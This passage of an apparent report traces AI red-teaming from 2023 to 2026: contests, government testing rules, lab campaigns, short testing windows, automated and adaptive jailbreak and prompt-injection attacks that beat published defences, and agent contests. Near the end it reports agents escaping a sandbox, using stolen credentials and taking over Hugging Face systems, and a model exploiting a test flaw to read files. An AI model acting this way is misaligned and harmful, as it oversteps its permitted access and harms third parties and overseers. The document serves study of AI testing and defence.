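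Humane Intelligence took the format to Asia in late 2024. It worked with IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, to have over 350 people from nine countries test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next edition, for which the regulator brought together over 80 participants and switched to a narrower subject, data leaks from AI applications.

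### Objections to the 2023 format

Security specialists objected to the name. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued, much as OpenAI had, that prompting a chatbot is closer to stress testing than to red-teaming. A real attacker might steal the model, corrupt its training data or take private information through connected software, and the contest tested none of this. CSET still thought the event was a good way to teach the public why AI needs better testing. Cattell later came to largely agree about the name. In an abstract for a 2024 talk, reproduced in the newsletter tl;dr sec, he called the event "misnamed" because work of this kind has no adversary.

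The developers' terms limited what outsiders could learn. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were more constraining than he would have liked, and the organisers expected the final report to omit comparisons between companies. Without those comparisons, readers cannot tell whether the failures were spread across all eight models or came mostly from the weakest.

*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (Iyengar, 2024) reports that the organisers said public red-teaming could not replace other measures, and that the contest covered only text. Their transparency report recommended large-scale data collection for finding "systemic, vs low-likelihood, harms". Crowds are good at finding systemic harms, but a worst-case claim also depends on the low-likelihood failures.

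### One model and its documentation, 2024

The second contest, in August 2024, was smaller and stricter. Contestants attacked one system, which combined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a separate model that screened for harmful requests and replies. They had to find flaws missing from the model card, which describes a model's purpose and performance. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims too ambitious to be true.

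*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the model card. AI Village had justified the change in its announcement by saying that a developer can dismiss a single bad reply as a fluke, since nobody expects a model to be right every time.

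According to an account one of the winners wrote for CSET, the claim on the card was that the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic reply doesn't contradict this claim, because it allows for a 5% failure rate. Ten or more failures in a hundred questions would be stronger evidence against it, because that would happen at most about 3% of the time if the claim were true.

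That calculation works only if the hundred questions fairly represent the ones the promise covers. A hacker who tried a thousand questions and reported the worst hundred would have shown nothing about the refusal rate. The contest software therefore recorded every prompt and reply, which stopped contestants from hiding failed attempts.

To report a systematic flaw rather than one bad reply, a hacker has to describe a class of inputs and show that the system fails on them more often than its documentation allows. This takes longer, but the developer learns much more about what to fix or warn users about.

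### How the winners found their flaws

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET research fellow, won the prize for best single submission and wrote the CSET account. Shea-Blymyer began with a conventional jailbreak, and the panel asked for more statistical detail before awarding it a bounty. A conversation with an organiser then led Shea-Blymyer to target the claims on the model card instead of the model itself.

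The card did not cover whether people could rely on the system for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked for help with laws that did not exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and the system summarised the bill as if it were real. This was a realistic danger, because lawyers had already got into trouble for filing court papers with cases that chatbots had made up. The panel liked the first eight prompts but wanted 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more about other fictitious documents. In response, the developers added a warning about professional advice to the card.

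McGregor and colleagues describe another winner, a security engineer who kept submitting individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. On the first day, the panel introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts alongside $500 bounties for systematic failures. By that evening, it had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because contestants could mass-produce them. The engineer later demonstrated broader ways around WildGuard and left with $2,350.

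The panel's rule made sense for improving a model card, but it would be wrong for testing a worst-case claim, because a single unrepresentative prompt can refute one. The many $50 jailbreaks were strong evidence that nobody could make such a claim for this system.

### What the organisers learned

Judging the reports was much of the work. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the contestant had shown one example of a known weakness. They also needed legal and other specialists to decide whether some outputs were harmful. Shea-Blymyer recalls that they began requiring English because they struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. CSET (2024) noted that software can repeat prompts many times to measure how often a failure occurs, but cannot determine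 which kinds of failure to look for.

While processing the reports, the panel discovered a mistake in its own system. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it was supposed to trigger a guaranteed refusal, but the software instead sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made the system easier to jailbreak, and contestants could not see the cause. McGregor and colleagues concluded that developers should document the performance of the whole system, because a small change in how its parts are connected can invalidate a result obtained for one of them.

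They also questioned the habit of presenting a model as suitable for almost everything and then ruling out uses as people find problems. The alternative is to list the uses for which the developer has evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. They compared this to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such a list gives testers a definite claim to check, though it won't stop an attacker.

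Cattell went further in DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, writing that public red-teaming of an AI model "is not possible" while documentation of what models are supposed to do remains so poor. Since no test can cover every input, he wanted permanent programmes through which outsiders could report flaws. Like Microsoft's red team, he thought AI security should aim to make successful attacks expensive rather than impossible. He also wanted any successful attack to be short-lived.

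## How red-teaming became a routine step before release, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their most powerful models before releasing them. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely reported tests by outsiders as well as by their own staff. But labs still mostly choose who tests a model, for how long and with what access, and outside testers often get about a week.

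### Promises, orders and laws

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to internal and external red-teaming for misuse, harm to society, and national security risks such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The agreement covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and it set no penalty for breaking it.

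Governments then added measures of their own. Of those still in force in the table, only the EU's duty is formally binding.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming before release | No |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports of red-team results to the government | Yes, until January 2025 |
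| Agreements with the UK and US testing institutes | Access to models, often before release | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models from August 2025 | Adversarial testing, with records | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A detailed way of meeting the Act's duties | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days of early access for the government | Not on paper |

President Joe Biden signed the first of the two US orders, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It defined AI red-teaming as organised testing to find an AI system's weaknesses, including discriminatory output, unexpected behaviour and potential misuse. It also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how their models had performed in such tests.

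Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order but found the definition "strikingly vague". It didn't specify which failures a team should look for, who should be on the team, what resources they need or what should happen to their findings. Both an afternoon of testing and a six-month campaign could have qualified. President Donald Trump revoked the order, including its reporting duty, on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

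The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, though they can use their own staff. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, but they can meet the testing duty itself by running tests and recording the results, even if the tests find many jailbreaks.

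### Government testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The US equivalent, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. Labs give both bodies access by agreement. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, most frontier labs have voluntarily committed to let CAISI test models before launch.

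Voluntary access can disappear quickly. In September 2026, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model UK AISI had not tested before release. A spokesperson said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both labs to withhold their next models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official who called this standing policy for every new frontier model.

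PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be a new name for CAISI. Government testers are useful partly because they have no stake in a launch, but that is harder to rely on under closer political control.

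### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or approval.

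An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

This order does not use the term "red-teaming". A benchmark of hacking ability measures what a model can do, not whether its safeguards will stop a criminal from using that ability. Officials could spend the 30 days attacking the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote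 in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not say which models it covered or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. By then the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which gave other labs a strong reason to volunteer, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request.

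### How a campaign works

None of these measures specifies how to red-team a model, so in practice the labs decide. The fullest public description of a lab's approach is the 2024 paper by Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI. They use "campaign" to mean a planned effort to test one system or one type of risk with outside experts.

OpenAI's staff start by listing possible risks. For each one, they try to identify what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. They use this list to decide which outside experts to recruit. They prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking by the model for GPT-4, but were more concerned about misleading images and stereotypes for the image generator DALL-E 3, so they needed different experts. The experts can then add risks to the list.

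OpenAI made recruitment more regular in September 2023 by setting up its Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid experts it could call on at any stage of development. OpenAI (2023) invited applications from more than two dozen fields, including chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics, and favoured people from a wide range of countries and people who spoke more than one language. This was a sensible response to the GPT-4 exercise, whose testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. But a member might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, so the network, like the DEF CON contest, was better suited to bringing in new kinds of tester than to keeping up an attack for weeks.

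The staff then choose which version of the model the testers will see, which involves the same trade-offs as in the GPT-4 exercise. They also choose how testers will access it. With a programming interface, testers can run scripts that send many prompts. Testing through the ordinary consumer product is slower but shows what customers will encounter. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side.

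OpenAI lets experts explore when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, but when it wants to check a known risk, it may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the reporting format. Feffer and colleagues point out that detailed instructions steer people towards the failures a company already expects, while vague ones can produce findings with little bearing on real use.

Each tester usually records the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. Someone at OpenAI must then decide whether the answer broke a rule, though sometimes no rule exists. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This could help a fraudster, and it was also not how the product should behave. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice.

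### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Expert campaigns are slow and expensive, so OpenAI tries to turn their findings into automated tests that it can run on every later model. For DALL-E 3, the company took prompts that red-teamers had written about a few kinds of harm and had GPT-4 generate many more like them. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it into something acceptable.

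The resulting benchmark started as a red-teaming exercise and has the same blind spots as the original testers. A thousand variations on one person's idea thoroughly cover the area around that idea but nothing outside it.

OpenAI has continued the practice with its recent models. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests, which rerun old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks, which can find failures that regression tests miss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of jailbreak tests involving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

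That is a large improvement on the same kind of test, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other safeguards, such as monitoring risky accounts, so the figure does not measure how often a real attacker would succeed. It does rule out a worst-case claim about the model's refusals alone.

### How long outsiders get

How much a campaign can find depends heavily on how long it lasts. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that labs and outside evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries could be wrong, although most quote a system card or an evaluator's report.

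The table lists one outside tester for each model. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The last column is a rough conversion into weekdays.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time | Weekdays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's external red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | 50 |
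| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
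| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Only the GPT-4o entry in the table reaches it. That entry is also the least comparable, because it covers the whole period when OpenAI had red-teamers at work, and nobody has disclosed how long any one of them had access. GPT-5 came closest among the rest. METR received its first version of the model four weeks (20 weekdays) before launch, but worked on it for three weeks.

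The comparison is a little unfair to the labs. Half of these models came out before the EU's testing duty took effect, and the Code's figure is for evaluations in general, including those by a lab's own staff, who may have much more time. Many labs disclose no figure, so the list may not be typical. The figures also do not show a steady decline, since METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks and then fell to two.

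A few days is still very little time for difficult testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Its decision to decline was more informative than a clean result from a rushed test would have been.

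By July 2026 some testers were complaining that labs gave them days where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Costs were rising too. One evaluation company considered building a harder hacking test from undisclosed software flaws, but a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. The new US order could give government testers 30 days (20 to 22 weekdays), more time than outsiders usually get, but it doesn't do the same for other testers.

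### What limited access hides

Outside testers often receive an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training has finished. METR, for example, had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week. As with GPT-4, outsiders' findings may not fully apply to the released model. Testers who see only early versions also can't check whether the lab's fixes worked.

Rate limits restrict how much a tester can try. Axios reports that researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its limit. The DeepMind team that automated red-teaming in 2022 asked its chatbot half a million questions in one experiment. At a limit of 1,000 questions an hour, that experiment would take almost three weeks. A criminal group with many accounts and no launch deadline could try far more than a rate-limited tester.

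Testers who can only type text and read the reply will miss failures that involve other kinds of input or output, such as GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices. A text-only test would have made one model that Microsoft's red team examined look much safer than it was. The model accepted both text and images, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions came in an image.

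Testers who only type prompts and read outputs also can't see the computation inside the model. Christiano's hope for adversarial training rested partly on giving the attacker tools to examine that computation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access may help researchers study how a model works and draw out its full abilities, but they consider the usual levels of access effective for assessing the risks of a release. I disagree when the risk is severe misuse, but their argument is reasonable for attackers who will see only the product. It is much weaker for a worst-case claim, which has to cover inputs that nobody would find by typing.

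Safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some models have also begun to recognise when someone is testing them.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows and limited access result from the arrangement being voluntary. Evaluators depend on the labs for access, so "you have to stay on their good side". This gives evaluators a reason to accept poor terms and soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to.

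Testing just before release may also come too late. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a dangerous model could do harm inside the lab before its release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a smaller incident, in which an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

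### The "security theater" argument

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They did not call the practice useless, and in all six exercises they examined, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected that people could conclude little from the exercises and that the results had few consequences.

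None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. Only three resulted in public examples of the harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its costs. Outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues also argued that conflicts of interest may keep a lab's own team from ever recommending that a launch be cancelled, while outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it.

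The absence of a cancelled launch is limited evidence, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, which are less likely to cover a model that a company quietly shelved after bad results. Red-teaming can also improve a product without stopping its release, which testing done only for show would not do. Testers of an early DALL-E system found a way around its defences against sexually explicit images, and Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch.

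The objection about consequences is harder to answer. If nobody decides in advance what result would be bad enough to delay a release, a lab can describe almost any result as a success. It can cite failures as proof that the testing works, or a lack of failures as evidence that the model is safe. Ahmad and colleagues concede much of this, writing that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

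Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. Most of the rest covered both. The division is debatable, since the first group of harms includes instructions for building bombs. Still, the counts suggest that the number of published attacks is a poor guide to how well the research covers the most serious failures.

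### Too narrow a target

In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues argued that developers spend too much effort on the model and too little on everything around it. They want red teams to work at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later it would look at how the system's parts interact, how users might come to rely on the system too much, and what a dishonest employee could do. They also note that most tests are in English and that many of the employees who run them have little training in law, history or other cultures.

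In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Many of those operations attacked whole systems, though some tested a model alone. The team starts with the damage an attack could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. In one video-processing product, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary software, through which an attacker could have reached Microsoft's internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. The product's developers updated the software and cut it off from the network.

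The team also tested for harms that can occur without an attacker. It studied how a chatbot responded to people in distress, and it ran prompts for pictures of secretaries and bosses 50 times each to see which genders an image generator drew. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, refusals learned from English training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data.

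This is good evidence that red-teaming need not be as narrow as Majumdar and colleagues describe, at least in a company with a large, permanent team. It is a weaker answer to Feffer and colleagues, because the paper describes only five cases from more than 80 operations, and Microsoft chose them. Microsoft's red team also identifies risks but leaves the remedies to the people who build each product, so although the team is independent, it has no power over the launch.

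Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They do not promise that enough testing will make a system safe, and they expect the work never to finish. In their view, today's attacks on AI will follow the same course as buffer overflows, a type of programming error that attackers exploited constantly in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated those errors, but layers of defence and safer design made them much less of a problem.

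## Automated attacks and what testing left uncovered, 2024 to 2026

Repeated rounds of attack and repair need a steady supply of new attacks, which people are slow to write. From 2024, researchers got much better at producing attacks automatically and broke nearly every published defence they tried. But several of the most troubling failures of 2026 happened without anyone attacking the model. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) broke into other organisations' computers, in some cases while their developers were testing something else.

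### Attackers that repeat themselves

DeepMind's automated attacker of 2022 got more offensive replies once the team rewarded it for them, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". Reinforcement learning causes this kind of repetition because it makes rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose an attacker has found a trick that works 95% of the time. An untried idea might work only 10% of the time at first, so trying it lowers the average reward, and training pushes the attacker back towards the trick. The attacker gets the same reward for the thousandth success with that trick as for the first, even though the developer learns almost nothing from it.

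Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained attacking models about the size of GPT-3.5 to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An attacker rewarded only for success, apart from a penalty for long prompts, succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly identical, scoring 0.02 on a measure of variety. A model without this training, which worked from an example, scored 0.24 but succeeded only 1% of the time.

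Their solution had two parts. They first used a language model to draw up thousands of separate goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply met it. Then they had the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for succeeding in a different way each time. For every attempt after the first, the reward was a product:

reward = success × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

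An attack earns very little reward if it fails or closely resembles an earlier one. The most refined version compared attacks only by style, so using the same trick to ask about two different crimes counted as repetition. It succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.48 for variety of style, up from 0.05 for the attacker trained only to succeed. The untrained model scored 0.67, so the method recovered much of the lost variety with a modest drop in successes.

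The attackers still drifted from their goals. When the researchers counted only replies that met the assigned goal, the success rate of the attackers trained over several attempts fell to 3%. Those attackers had mostly learned to satisfy a second judge, which looked for unsafe content of any kind. A rival method scored fairly well for variety even though its attacks looked much alike to a human reader. Variety scores also compare attacks only with each other, so they can't reveal a kind of attack that is missing from the set. Training attackers this way gives developers a wider range of failures to fix, but they still don't know how many they have missed.

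### How the number of attempts changes the result

A model that refuses a request once may comply later, because its replies are partly random and small changes in wording can alter them. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied a program that keeps resubmitting a harmful request in slightly different forms. The paper used 159 requests and counted a request as broken if any attempt produced harmful information. Its success rate is therefore a share of requests, not of attempts, and can rise but not fall as the program keeps trying.

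| Attempts allowed per request | Requests broken on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- |
| 1, with the request unaltered | 0.6% |
| Up to 100 | 41% |
| Up to 10,000 | 78% |

Anthropic could truthfully have reported an attack success rate of 0.6% or 78% for the same model and the same requests, depending on how many attempts the test allowed. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000 attempts. With a limit of 100 attempts, the attack program succeeded on half the requests to GPT-4o at a cost of $9. The researchers read every output that their automated judge flagged, so the judge's false alarms do not explain why the rate rose with more attempts.

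Whether a prompt worked depended largely on chance. When the researchers resubmitted a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. A single refusal therefore shows a tester only one of the model's possible replies. If a model answers a dangerous request once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries ten times will probably see only refusals, but an attacker who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly get an answer.

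The figures come from 2024 models. They describe models more than complete products, because a lab that monitors its users could notice thousands of similar requests from one account and ban it. Hughes and colleagues also used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast results at 10,000, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the simple curve they used. A success rate means little unless the lab also states how many attempts it allowed.

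### Twelve defences against a stronger attacker

Repetition is a crude strategy because it is not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its user.

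Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%, and stock attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. When Nasr and colleagues tailored an attack to each defence, the success rates were much higher.

| Type of defence | Success rate under adaptive attack |
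| --- | --- |
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON, 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

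The team also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a selection of comparable cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. A lab relying on the automated search alone would therefore have missed failures that people could find. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the search, because the contestants' figure combines the results of hundreds of people.

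Hughes and colleagues had already broken a model protected by Circuit Breakers on 52% of requests. The two set-ups differ, but a developer who had tested only against the 2024 attack could have concluded that the defence stopped about half of harmful requests. Uesato and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers in 2018. Nasr and colleagues complain that language-model researchers have largely forgotten that lesson and test defences less rigorously than researchers did a decade ago.

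These results count strongly against worst-case claims for the 12 defences. They are weaker evidence about attackers with limited resources, because the team deliberately assumed plenty of computing power to test whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much work that would take. The automated attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues could still get past several filters used together, but they accept that filters are worth having because filters stop careless or unskilled attackers.

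### Why a fixed test set overstates safety

Suppose the pharmacy chain retrains its chatbot on the tester's forty messages, then sends them again, and the chatbot refuses every one. The result is accurate, and the chain should repeat the test after every update in case the old failure returns. But the test no longer gives a fair idea of how the chatbot handles messages it wasn't trained on.

Published test sets have the same problem on a larger scale. They consist largely of attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers can train against those attacks, deliberately or because their training data includes them. In most uses of machine learning, an overfitted system still does reasonably well on cases similar to its training examples, but in security, an attacker who learns that familiar attacks no longer work will look for an unfamiliar one. Nasr and colleagues found that defences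 that stopped nearly every attack in public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

In the earlier notation, a fixed test set keeps T the same while the developer changes the system to reduce W(T). An attacker chooses from the rest of S after the developer has finished. A score on a fixed set is useful for comparing two models or checking an old repair, but it does not estimate what a determined attacker could do.

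Nasr and colleagues accept that adaptive tests cannot prove a defence robust either, and they warn developers against simply training models to resist the attacks in their paper.

### The agent contest of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several labs. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 frontier models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings. They had tools for tasks such as looking up medical records or buying goods, and each agent had rules about what it must not do.

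The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. When the organisers counted success by session instead, the average was 12.7%. A reader comparing the contest with another test therefore has to know whether each figure is per attempt or per session. Every model repeatedly broke its rules on every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

Indirect attacks, which plant instructions in material the agent will read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. A lab that tested only by chatting with the agent would have missed its greater vulnerability to indirect attacks.

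The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attempt per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, most models approached 100%. These percentages overstate how often new attacks would work, because the organisers had picked attacks that had already succeeded. But they are strong evidence that attacks carry over between models, especially models from the same developer. When one model withstands testing, that therefore gives little independent assurance about a related model.

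More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks on them succeeded at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Giving models more time to reason made no consistent difference. These results support FAR.AI's warning in 2023 that robustness might lag behind ability.

The link could change, since the contest tested models from early 2025. Attacks in the contest succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude models, and OpenAI later reported large gains in how often GPT-6 Astra refused forbidden hacking requests. Labs can evidently improve robustness by working on it, but the contest gives reason to doubt that robustness will improve on its own as models become more capable.

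### What a test would have to cover

The gap between direct and indirect attacks is a problem of coverage. A single number can't measure coverage, because at least five dimensions matter for current models, and a test can be thorough on one while barely covering another.

| Dimension | A case in which it mattered |
| --- | --- |
| Language | A DEF CON contestant found that models stated falsehoods confidently more often in German than in English |
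| Type of harm | Researchers saw no attempt to get malicious code among almost 39,000 attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers |
| Tools | Planted instructions beat agents almost five times as often as direct requests did |
| Length of conversation | Examples of good behaviour had reduced toxic replies to fixed prompts, but they barely helped against people who could respond to each answer |
| Deployment setting | A mistake in how the 2024 contest's organisers connected two models made the whole system easier to jailbreak |

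Ten languages, twenty types of harm, ten sets of tools, five conversation lengths and five deployment settings make 50,000 combinations. The 2025 contest averaged about 82,000 attempts per model. If contestants had spread those attempts evenly, each combination would have received fewer than two. The success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts show that two refusals are weak evidence that further attempts would fail.

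Testers should not give every combination equal attention, because some matter far more than others. They can skip one if they have good reason to think that results from another carry over. Microsoft found, for example, that refusals its Phi-3.5 models learned in English worked well in three other languages. But the safety argument then relies partly on the assumption that results carry over, and somebody has to check it.

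A list of dimensions also includes only what its author thought of. All five in the table could describe a test in which a hostile person tries to misuse a model, but they would not lead a tester to consider what an agent might do to a third party while carrying out an ordinary instruction.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for answers elsewhere. They escaped through an unknown flaw in a shared software service and found other people's login credentials on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they took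 over parts of Hugging Face's working systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its systems. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies connected their cases on 20 July.

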